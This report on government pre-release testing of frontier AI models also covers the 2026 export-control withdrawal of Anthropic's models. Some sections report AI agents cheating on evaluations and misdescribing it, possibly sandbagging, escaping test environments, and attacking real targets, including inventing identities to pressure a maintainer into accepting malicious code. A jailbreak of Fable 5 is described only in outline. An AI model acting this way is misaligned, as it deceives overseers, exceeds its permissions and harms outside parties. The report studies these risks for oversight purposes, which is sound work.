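A draft that Donald Trump declined to sign in May, which Gizmodo obtained, would have set the limit at 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

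In return for access, the government must accept "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property and how it uses the model. The order leaves those rules to the framework. Under its closing provisions, the order creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to sue under some other law or agreement.

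The order does not specify what happens when a model does alarmingly well on the test, and it gives no agency power to delay the release or require changes. Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But that clause applies only to section 3, so it does not limit the government's powers under other laws, including the export controls that Lutnick used against Anthropic ten days later.

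### The framework of August 2026

The agencies finished the voluntary framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House went through the framework with a small group of companies on 4 August but has refused to publish it. The account below therefore relies on people at or near those meetings and on a government list of withheld documents.

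The document is short. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list, which describes a seven-page file dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the fullest account of the contents, gives these terms:

- A covered model is closed, meaning that the developer does not let others download it. It has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks.
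- Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review, rather than a single agency.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.
- Developers should submit a version as close as possible to the one they plan to release.

The reported definition of a covered model differs from the one in the order, which refers only to cyber capabilities and does not mention whether a model is closed. "National security risks" could also include help with biological weapons. The agencies may have widened the definition, or they may still use the classified cyber test to decide which models are covered. Axios found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", so a developer would have to ask whether its model is covered.

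It is also unclear whose employees the limit covers. Nolan suggests that it restricts the developer's own staff, who would lose some use of their model while the government examined it. That would be a real burden, because AI companies use their newest models in their own research. But the order calls for protection against insider threats as a condition of the government's access, so the limit could equally apply to officials.

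The evidence about trusted partners is better. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld records include 28 messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, naming the partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The government took the names from confidential customer lists that companies had sent to ONCD. In practice, the "joint" choice seems to begin with the developer's customers, and the government then approves some of them.

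The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The first date fits the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI limited on 26 June to customers approved by the administration (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Earlier that month, OpenAI had said that it would comply with the order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). It now said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

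One way for AISI to get a covered model early would be as a trusted partner, but nobody outside the process knows whether a foreign government can be one. Axios asked Britain about this for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) and got no reply. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, RUSI, a British defence think tank, objects more generally that a few people are deciding who may use these models, on terms that others cannot see.

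It is also unclear how many companies have joined. Nolan reports that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. Rozen notes in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) that officials also did not explain how they would report the test results.

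The three routes compare as follows:

| | AISI | CAISI | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Public promises and non-binding memoranda | Voluntary agreement with each developer | Voluntary framework, unpublished |
| Risks | Any serious risk that AISI chooses to study | National security, chiefly cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber in the order; "national security" in reports of the framework |
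| What the developer provides | Models, sometimes with safeguards off, and details of the safeguards | Models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | A closed model, close to release |
| Time | No published limit | No published limit | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Afterwards | Feedback to the developer; some results published | Feedback to the developer and other agencies | Early release to approved partners; use of results unknown |

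### Developers who stay out

Because the US system is voluntary, a large company can stay outside it. In June 2026, Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement to share its models with the government, according to a New York Times story relayed by Reuters. Meta had already launched its Muse Spark model in April. The company hoped to sign an agreement soon, and a Commerce Department spokesman quoted in The San Juan Daily Star called talks over such agreements routine.

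Industry figures worry that smaller companies which missed the August briefing know too little about the terms to volunteer, Semafor reports.

The American procedure is voluntary, but refusing has become harder for the largest American developers. Ropes & Gray expects the procedure to become a standard that companies feel obliged to meet once their competitors take part. The U.S. government has also shown that it can take a model off the market. Britain has no comparable threat, so AISI has to make its tests useful enough that developers want them.

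That still leaves companies with little to lose. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, by Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), argues that the order created the basis for a workable system but should have made it mandatory.

### Models outside the cyber threshold

If the agencies apply the order as written, a model that is dangerous only in biology or chemistry gets no 30-day review by the wider group of agencies and no government-approved list of early users, even if CAISI tests it. A broader reading of "national security risks" would cover such a model, but nobody has confirmed that the agencies read it that way.

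Because the threshold is secret, a developer may not know in advance whether a model will cross it, as Ropes & Gray points out. The developer can ask, but only if it already suspects that the model is good enough at hacking to warrant asking. There is a reasonable case for keeping some of the test secret, though, since a company could train a model to score just below a published threshold.

AISI has no such threshold. It can ask to see a model because of the model's biological knowledge, skill at persuasion or tendency to evade control, but the developer may refuse.

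### Open-weight and foreign models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The American framework leaves these models out and expressly avoids restricting them once they are public. This omission is odd because only a test before release could keep a dangerous open model out of circulation. A developer can withdraw a closed model or repair its safeguards after release, but cannot recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

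Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, as saying that a voluntary procedure was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. It also quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in Joe Biden's White House, who thinks the exclusion could help Chinese open-source companies. But Nolan reports that some American companies that release open models fear customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

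Hoefer is right about China, but that does not explain why the framework also leaves out American open models, whose developers could volunteer. Both governments can download the weights of Chinese models and test them after release, but neither has a reliable way to see them earlier. The Chinese company Zhipu was among the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were not.

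Developers in other countries may also hesitate to send an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency. Ropes & Gray warns that their governments could object on security grounds. AISI may be easier for these developers to deal with because it is a civilian body, although its ties to GCHQ could raise a milder version of the same concern.

### Models that stay inside the company

Developers use their new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. OpenAI, for example, announced o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that by early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Executive Order 14409 counts its 30 days back from a planned release, so a company that doesn't plan a release doesn't have to start the process. The institute gives the example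 of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that has never released a model.

An unreleased model can do harm. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that OpenAI researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving one another notes on how to get around obstacles. A review 30 days before launch could have come too late to prevent the break-in.

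The America First Policy Institute proposes three possible remedies:

- The agencies could interpret the existing framework to include any model that matches or beats the best the company already has, as soon as it reaches that level.
- The president could require leading companies to hand such models over.
- Companies could report regularly, perhaps every month, on what their internal models can do and how much computing power they devote to running them.

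CAISI had tested some unreleased models by May, so the institute overstates the problem when it calls these models "entirely unknown" to the government. But companies had chosen to share the models that CAISI tested. The first remedy would need no new law, because the order already lets developers ask about models "under development". In August, however, officials asked for versions close to release instead.

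Monthly reports seem the most practical place to start. The government could use them to decide which models to ask about, without having to test every experimental version. AISI could use them too, although companies would again have to submit them voluntarily.

### Too little time

Thirty days is enough time to run automated benchmarks repeatedly and have specialists attack a model's safeguards, but it is short for a human uplift study, the slowest kind of test. The Congressional Research Service lists an insufficient review period among the order's possible weaknesses.

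AISI has no fixed testing period, so it can run longer projects when a developer is willing but cannot insist on even a week. When AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, they called the findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

Testing a nearly finished model gives results that apply more closely to the released version, since late changes in training can alter what a model does. But it leaves even less time to fix problems before release. If testers find a serious flaw in the last week, the developer must either delay a launch it may already have planned around or release the model and repair it afterwards.

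## What each body tests and what it has found

AISI and CAISI test models in much the same way, and CAISI runs some of its tests on software that AISI wrote. But AISI reports mostly on the leading American models and on a wide range of dangers, while nearly all of CAISI's public assessments since 2025 are of Chinese models. The NSA keeps its benchmark classified.

### How a government evaluation works

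Testers first choose a danger and a model worth testing for it. AISI said in October 2024 that it focused on systems likely to match or beat the best existing models. The testers then have to turn the danger into tasks that a computer or an expert can mark.

Hacking ability is fairly easy to test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, testers hide a string of characters (the flag) in a computer system, and the model succeeds if it breaks in and finds the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to chain many such steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates an attack on a company in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the entire network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

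Biology is harder to test because testers cannot use the real task. They use substitutes, such as asking a model to write a laboratory protocol or work out why an experiment failed, and compare its answers with those of people who have PhDs in the subject. Human uplift studies also need a comparison group limited to the "status quo", such as an ordinary internet search. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government testing institutes, also describes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a given way. Testers need to measure both ability and propensity because a model may be able to deceive its operator but rarely do it.

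For longer tasks, testers connect the model to a program that carries out its commands, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. They also limit the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), which strongly affects the results. In April 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a range, and its performance was still improving at that limit. A tester who could afford fewer tokens would therefore have reported weaker performance.

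The same model can solve a task on one try and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task, often five or ten times. They compare the average score with those of earlier models or humans, check the logs for signs that the model took a shortcut, and send the developer their results.

### Inspect and the research grants

AISI wrote a tool called Inspect to do this work and made it open source in spring 2024. Inspect manages prompts, the tools a model may use, multi-turn conversations, and grading by a second model. AISI has since added dozens of ready-made tests, a kit for isolating agents from other systems, and a program for searching logs.

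CAISI used Inspect's built-in agent for its hacking and software tests of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Sharing a tool makes it easier for the two institutes to check each other's work, but a fault in Inspect could affect results in both countries. Their scores are also not directly comparable if they use different tasks and budgets.

AISI also funds outside researchers. Its largest programme, the Alignment Project, chose its first 60 projects in February 2026. By then, new partners had brought the total fund to £27 million. An earlier programme awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 for work on making society more resilient to AI. AISI has also offered bounties for new tests, a sensible way to get tasks in subjects outside its staff's expertise.

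### What AISI has found

AISI has published work in five broad areas, some of it much closer to a release decision than the rest:

- **Cyber.** AISI measures how well models find and exploit weaknesses, and how fast they are improving.
- **Chemistry and biology.** Besides comparing models with experts, AISI has tested whether developers can make a biological model safer by removing dangerous material from its training data. In October 2026 it found that this worked well but might not survive further training by somebody else.
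- **Safeguards.** Specialists attack the protections around a model and tell the developer what they found.
- **Autonomy and control.** Tests cover whether agents can copy themselves, break out of a closed environment or sabotage research. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.
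- **Effects on society.** AISI studies persuasion, fraud, the information that voters get from chatbots, and whether AI makes office workers more productive.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, whose only edition so far came out in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. In chemistry and biology, the best models did better than PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. In 2023, models could do cybersecurity tasks suited to somebody with less than a year of experience. They have since completed some that typically need ten years or more. Their success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to more than 40%.

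The biology result, which sounds the most alarming, mostly reflects the quality of a model's advice. A beginner with a better protocol than an expert would write may still ruin the experiment, and only an uplift study can show how often that happens.

Safeguards improved over the same period. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's specialists needed to find a general way around a model's rules rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. They still found some way past the protections of every system they tested. A delay of several hours could deter a casual user, but probably not a well-organised group.

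AISI's estimates of cyber progress quickly became outdated. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, 2026) gives a revised estimate from February of 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI wasn't sure whether they marked a new, faster trend, and two models are too few to establish one.

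AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, the first of those models, solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers in that range, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial systems.

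About a month later, AISI tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), quoting AISI's account, reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed it before.

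Both ranges were easier than many real targets because they had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

AISI's work on persuasion has no counterpart at CAISI. In December 2025 *Science* published AISI's large-scale experimental study of how conversational AI persuades people. In April 2026 AISI reported that the way users phrase their messages affects how sycophantic a model is, or how readily it flatters or agrees with them. In June it released a test, in five languages, of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked.

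### What CAISI has found about Chinese models

In 2025, CAISI's first large evaluation of Chinese systems compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to GovConExec's *NIST Review*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, although its products were contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models.

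CAISI also asked each model questions from a fixed set and counted how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points the answers agreed with. CAISI (2025) repeated the test on a larger set of questions in December, so the new scores cannot be compared directly with the old ones.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI (2026) published in May shows its method best. CAISI chose nine benchmarks in five subjects before it saw the results, and two of the nine used questions that the public could not see. It then combined the scores with a technique from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question at the same time. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving it is

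*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI converts ability into a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4's. If DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

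CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was roughly eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. The scores on individual benchmarks help to explain the disagreement:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics contests | 96–100% | 96–97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public | 79% | 46% |
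| Rewriting software in another language, not public | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |

DeepSeek may have trained its model with the public tests in mind, but the small gap on the mathematics contests does not show that it did anything improper. Those contests have become so easy that good models get similar scores.

CAISI's job includes promoting American AI, which is an obvious reason to be suspicious of this evaluation. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI, including supporting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad and tracking competition with China. Choosing the benchmarks in advance is a good defence against this suspicion. CAISI also published a result unfavourable to American companies, finding that DeepSeek V4 cost less than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

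CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Its general abilities resembled those of an American model from December 2025, and its hacking abilities resembled those of a model from February 2026. AISI, using its own cyber tests, put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models. The two institutes used different tests and reached similar estimates of GLM-5.2's hacking ability, which makes the estimate more believable than either result alone.

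NIST (2026) describes GLM-5.2's safeguards as potentially more robust than those of the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, but warns that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

Senator Budd had asked in June about the reported order to stop publishing. If there was such an order, the July assessment shows that it did not cover Chinese models. CAISI later assessed another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, after its release in August. The comparisons in these assessments are among the few public sources of CAISI's scores for recent American models.

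### Biology, standards and NIST's new platform

CAISI has published much less about biological and chemical weapons. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists both among the center's priorities, but none of the center's recent public assessments is devoted to either. The science benchmarks in the DeepSeek evaluation test knowledge and reasoning, which are only loosely related to whether a model would help someone make a weapon. CAISI may have better evidence in unpublished results.

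The center's standards work fills part of the gap. In November 2026 it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's term for AI.) Good uplift studies are slow and expensive, so a small office may have more influence by telling others how to run them than by running a few itself.

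NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gives similar guidance for automated tests. A companion publication covers statistics, and NIST tried out its methods on results from 22 frontier models. It argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use, since the choice affects how certain a result looks. This matters for results like the Mythos figures above, which come from ten attempts at each range. All this guidance is voluntary.

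In July 2026 a different division of NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which is separate from CAISI's programme. NIST (2026) invites researchers to submit private datasets with a task attached, and developers to submit models. NIST runs the models on data that nobody could have used for training and scores them all the same way. The first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. AITE therefore measures whether models are useful and reliable at particular jobs. It has little to do with dangerous capabilities so far, but its use of hidden data would suit tests of them well.

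### The NSA's classified benchmark

The NSA's benchmark tests hacking ability, but the government has not published the tasks, the token budget, the number of attempts, the passing score or the results for any model. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) describes 132 pages of records that the government released after a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy, and concludes that almost nobody knows what the framework contains.

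The NSA could well have the best cyber test of the three bodies. Its staff know how real attacks on defended networks work, and AISI's public ranges have lacked defenders. But outsiders can't catch the NSA's mistakes, an objection the Federation of American Scientists has raised. One easy mistake would be giving models too few tokens.

### Which risks each body covers

| Risk | AISI | CAISI | NSA benchmark |
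|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes, but little published | Not in the order |
| Weak safeguards | Yes | Yes, published for Chinese models | Unknown |
| Self-copying, sabotage, loss of control | Yes | No dedicated test published | Unknown |
| Persuasion and fraud | Yes | No test published | Unknown |
| Chinese state talking points | No test published | Yes | Unknown |
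| Cost and spread of Chinese models | Not a focus | Yes | Unknown |

The most important difference between the two bodies is in their work on loss of control. CAISI's staff have studied agents that cheat on tests, and the center helped write guidance on agents that misbehave during training. But CAISI has published nothing like AISI's tests of whether a model would sabotage research or copy itself. In 2026, agents from several companies broke into outside systems during testing, so the risk is no longer speculative and governments can't safely leave it for later.

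The political tests matter less for public safety, though they could help a government department choose a chatbot. Testing every country's models for political slant with the same questions would be more informative.

### Cheating and models that recognise a test

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that completing a task conclusively establishes a lower bound on a model's abilities, although the ability may not carry over to other settings. Cheating weakens that claim, because a model that looks up the answer has not shown that it can do the task.

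In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI searched the center's old test logs for cheating by models. Models had found answers on the internet, looked up corrected versions of the software they were supposed to repair, and crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. On three of the center's benchmarks, cheating produced successful solutions in 0.1% to 4.8% of logs, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating. Most of those rates are too low to change a ranking, but they are minimum estimates for older models.

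By July 2026 the problem looked worse. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on AISI's cyber tests. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described these attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. AISI reviews the logs by hand before publishing a score and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its results, but it admits that its methods may work less well on more capable models.

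This review takes time, which makes short testing windows a bigger problem. Testers who find that a model cheated may have to repair the task and start again.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. It could be more careful than usual, or do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In April 2026 AISI put an agent in a closed environment and found that, despite measures to prevent this, it could identify the institute by name, infer who one of its operators was and reconstruct part of the institute's recent research.

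If a model recognises that it is being tested, this probably makes capability tests less unreliable than propensity tests. Completing a 32-step attack shows that a model has the skill, even if it knows the network is fake. But a model may behave well in a test of honesty only because it recognised the test.

### Security of the test environment

On 21 July 2026, in its work on cheating, AISI described a model whose task was impossible because of a setup mistake. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. It did no damage, and AISI tightened its security. A more serious incident began four days later.

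AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. These were the July tests with internet access and without the developers' cyber safeguards, which AISI set up this way to see the models' full abilities. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

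Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, across 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are not a general measure of either model, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the runs live. AISI noticed it on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour. Some of the tasks were again misconfigured, which led the agent to believe it could not solve them within the rules. In other runs, it broke the rules even though it had the instructions it needed. AISI could not tell when the agent understood that its targets were real. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* emphasised the deception, which AISI said was more severe than it had anticipated.

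AISI has since promised live monitoring, tighter limits on internet access and better checks that tasks are solvable. In October, NIST and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents of this kind, which they wrote with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, according to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026). The practices apply especially to unreleased models with reduced safeguards, the kind governments ask developers to provide.

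An agent in a sealed network cannot do everything that a real attacker could, so tighter security can make its score somewhat low. Tighter security is still the better choice for most tests, because a government can tolerate a low score more easily than an attack on the public caused by its own test.

### From a score to a release decision

Even an accurate score is not enough to decide whether a developer should release a model. AISI's finding that Mythos Preview could take over a small, undefended network might justify holding the model back, releasing it first to defenders, or releasing it with stronger filters. The choice depends on how many real networks are that weak, how fast their owners can repair them, and what attackers can already use.

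Developers have drawn different conclusions from similar scores. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI launched GPT-5.5. Sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) consider the two models equal on a range of cyber benchmarks. Both release decisions might be defensible if the companies' safeguards differed enough, but capability scores don't measure safeguards.

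A fixed threshold like the NSA's would treat such models alike, provided the agency kept it up to date. In about a year, models went from solving none of AISI's expert-level tasks to solving 73%. Every leading model would soon have passed any threshold set on that test in early 2025, including models that by then added little to what attackers already had.

If open-weight models match today's closed ones at cyber tasks within four to seven months, holding back a closed model mainly gives defenders that much time to prepare. That time could be very valuable, but only if they get access to the model or to the software flaws it has found.

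Jake Taylor, who helped set up the American center, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that powerful systems need consistent checks against safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". He is right that a developer cannot plan around a test it does not understand. But CAISI's experience with DeepSeek is a reason not to publish every question, since the model looked much better on the benchmarks its developer had chosen. Governments could publish the method, the budget and what a given score means, and keep the questions secret.

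## How the US government has restricted model releases

In June 2026 the US government used export controls, which are laws meant mainly to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It then asked OpenAI to launch its newest model only to a short list of approved customers, and OpenAI agreed. Officials had no finished test or procedure to follow, because agencies were still writing the framework that Executive Order 14409 had called for on 2 June.

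### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. The public got Fable 5, which has strong safeguards against use for hacking, and a small group of cyber defenders got Mythos 5, which has fewer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and that none found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

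Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower trick that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the government.

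Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then held tense calls for about a day with officials including Howard Lutnick, Sean Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone and complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

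Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked with the government on a fix. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also refuses more harmless coding requests than the old one did. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

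At the same time, Anthropic announced that it would give government officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work beside government testers, and set aside computing power for government research. Some of these commitments continued work Anthropic was already doing, so it is hard to tell how much it agreed to because of the shutdown.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

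The government next asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. This was the first time it had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the model would go first to a small group of partners because of the request, according to The Information. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) identifies the offices that made the request as ONCD and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It also describes a conversation the same day in which Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of government had "tested and approved" the model, in the words of Axios' source.

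OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, write that OpenAI shared the companies' names with officials, who gave feedback.

OpenAI's own tests had placed the model below the company's highest level of cyber risk. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that Sol, the strongest version, found bugs in the software behind two major web browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack by itself. The government was therefore stricter than OpenAI's own policy required. OpenAI objected that such delays also keep the best tools from cyber defenders.

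In early July, the talks turned to future models. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that officials and companies were negotiating benchmarks, timelines and who could have access. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. Officials continued to approve early users of new models into September.

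### How an export control closed a product to everyone

Export controls restrict what people may send out of the United States. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on items with both civilian and military uses. If BIS requires a licence for an item, nobody may export it without one.

Before June, the bureau's use of these rules on AI had been almost entirely to control chips. The Biden administration added the weights of some advanced models to the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced four months later that it would rescind the rule.

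The law reached ordinary users of a chatbot in four steps:

1. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular item now needs a licence. The letter is private and takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually comes before a new regulation.
2. The rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. It does not apply to American citizens or lawful permanent residents.
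3. The letter to Anthropic covered both kinds of export, sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreigners in the United States. Commerce counted letting somebody use a model as exporting it.
4. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could only comply by shutting out Americans too.

The letter also created problems for Anthropic's customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that a foreign employee could break the rules without logging in to Claude, for example by using an internal tool that sent requests to Fable 5 in the background. In Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026), former official Chris McGuire recalled that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule because of the effect on business.

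Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted the model to be unavailable to everyone and knew that a ban on foreigners would achieve this. That is plausible, since officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release. But HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it can collect citizenship data. If the company can identify its American users next time, a similar ban might let them keep a model that everyone else loses.

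A company has few ways to resist such a letter. It can apply for the licence or appeal to the under secretary who oversees BIS, but the control normally stays in force during an appeal. The 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people usually challenge federal agencies in court, so a lawsuit would have to rely on narrower arguments, chiefly that the bureau exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic negotiated, which got its models back sooner than a lawsuit probably would have.

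### Whether the order was legal

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal basis plausible. Bloomberg first made the letter public a day later, and its contents made the government's case look weaker.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Commerce cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela. Commerce applied it to all foreigners, including Canadians and Britons, and didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The other provision allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits better, but Commerce still has to show there was an export to control.

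The hardest part for the government is showing that letting someone use a model releases technology. A Fable 5 user types a question and gets an answer, but the weights, which are the technology in the most obvious sense, stay on a server. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

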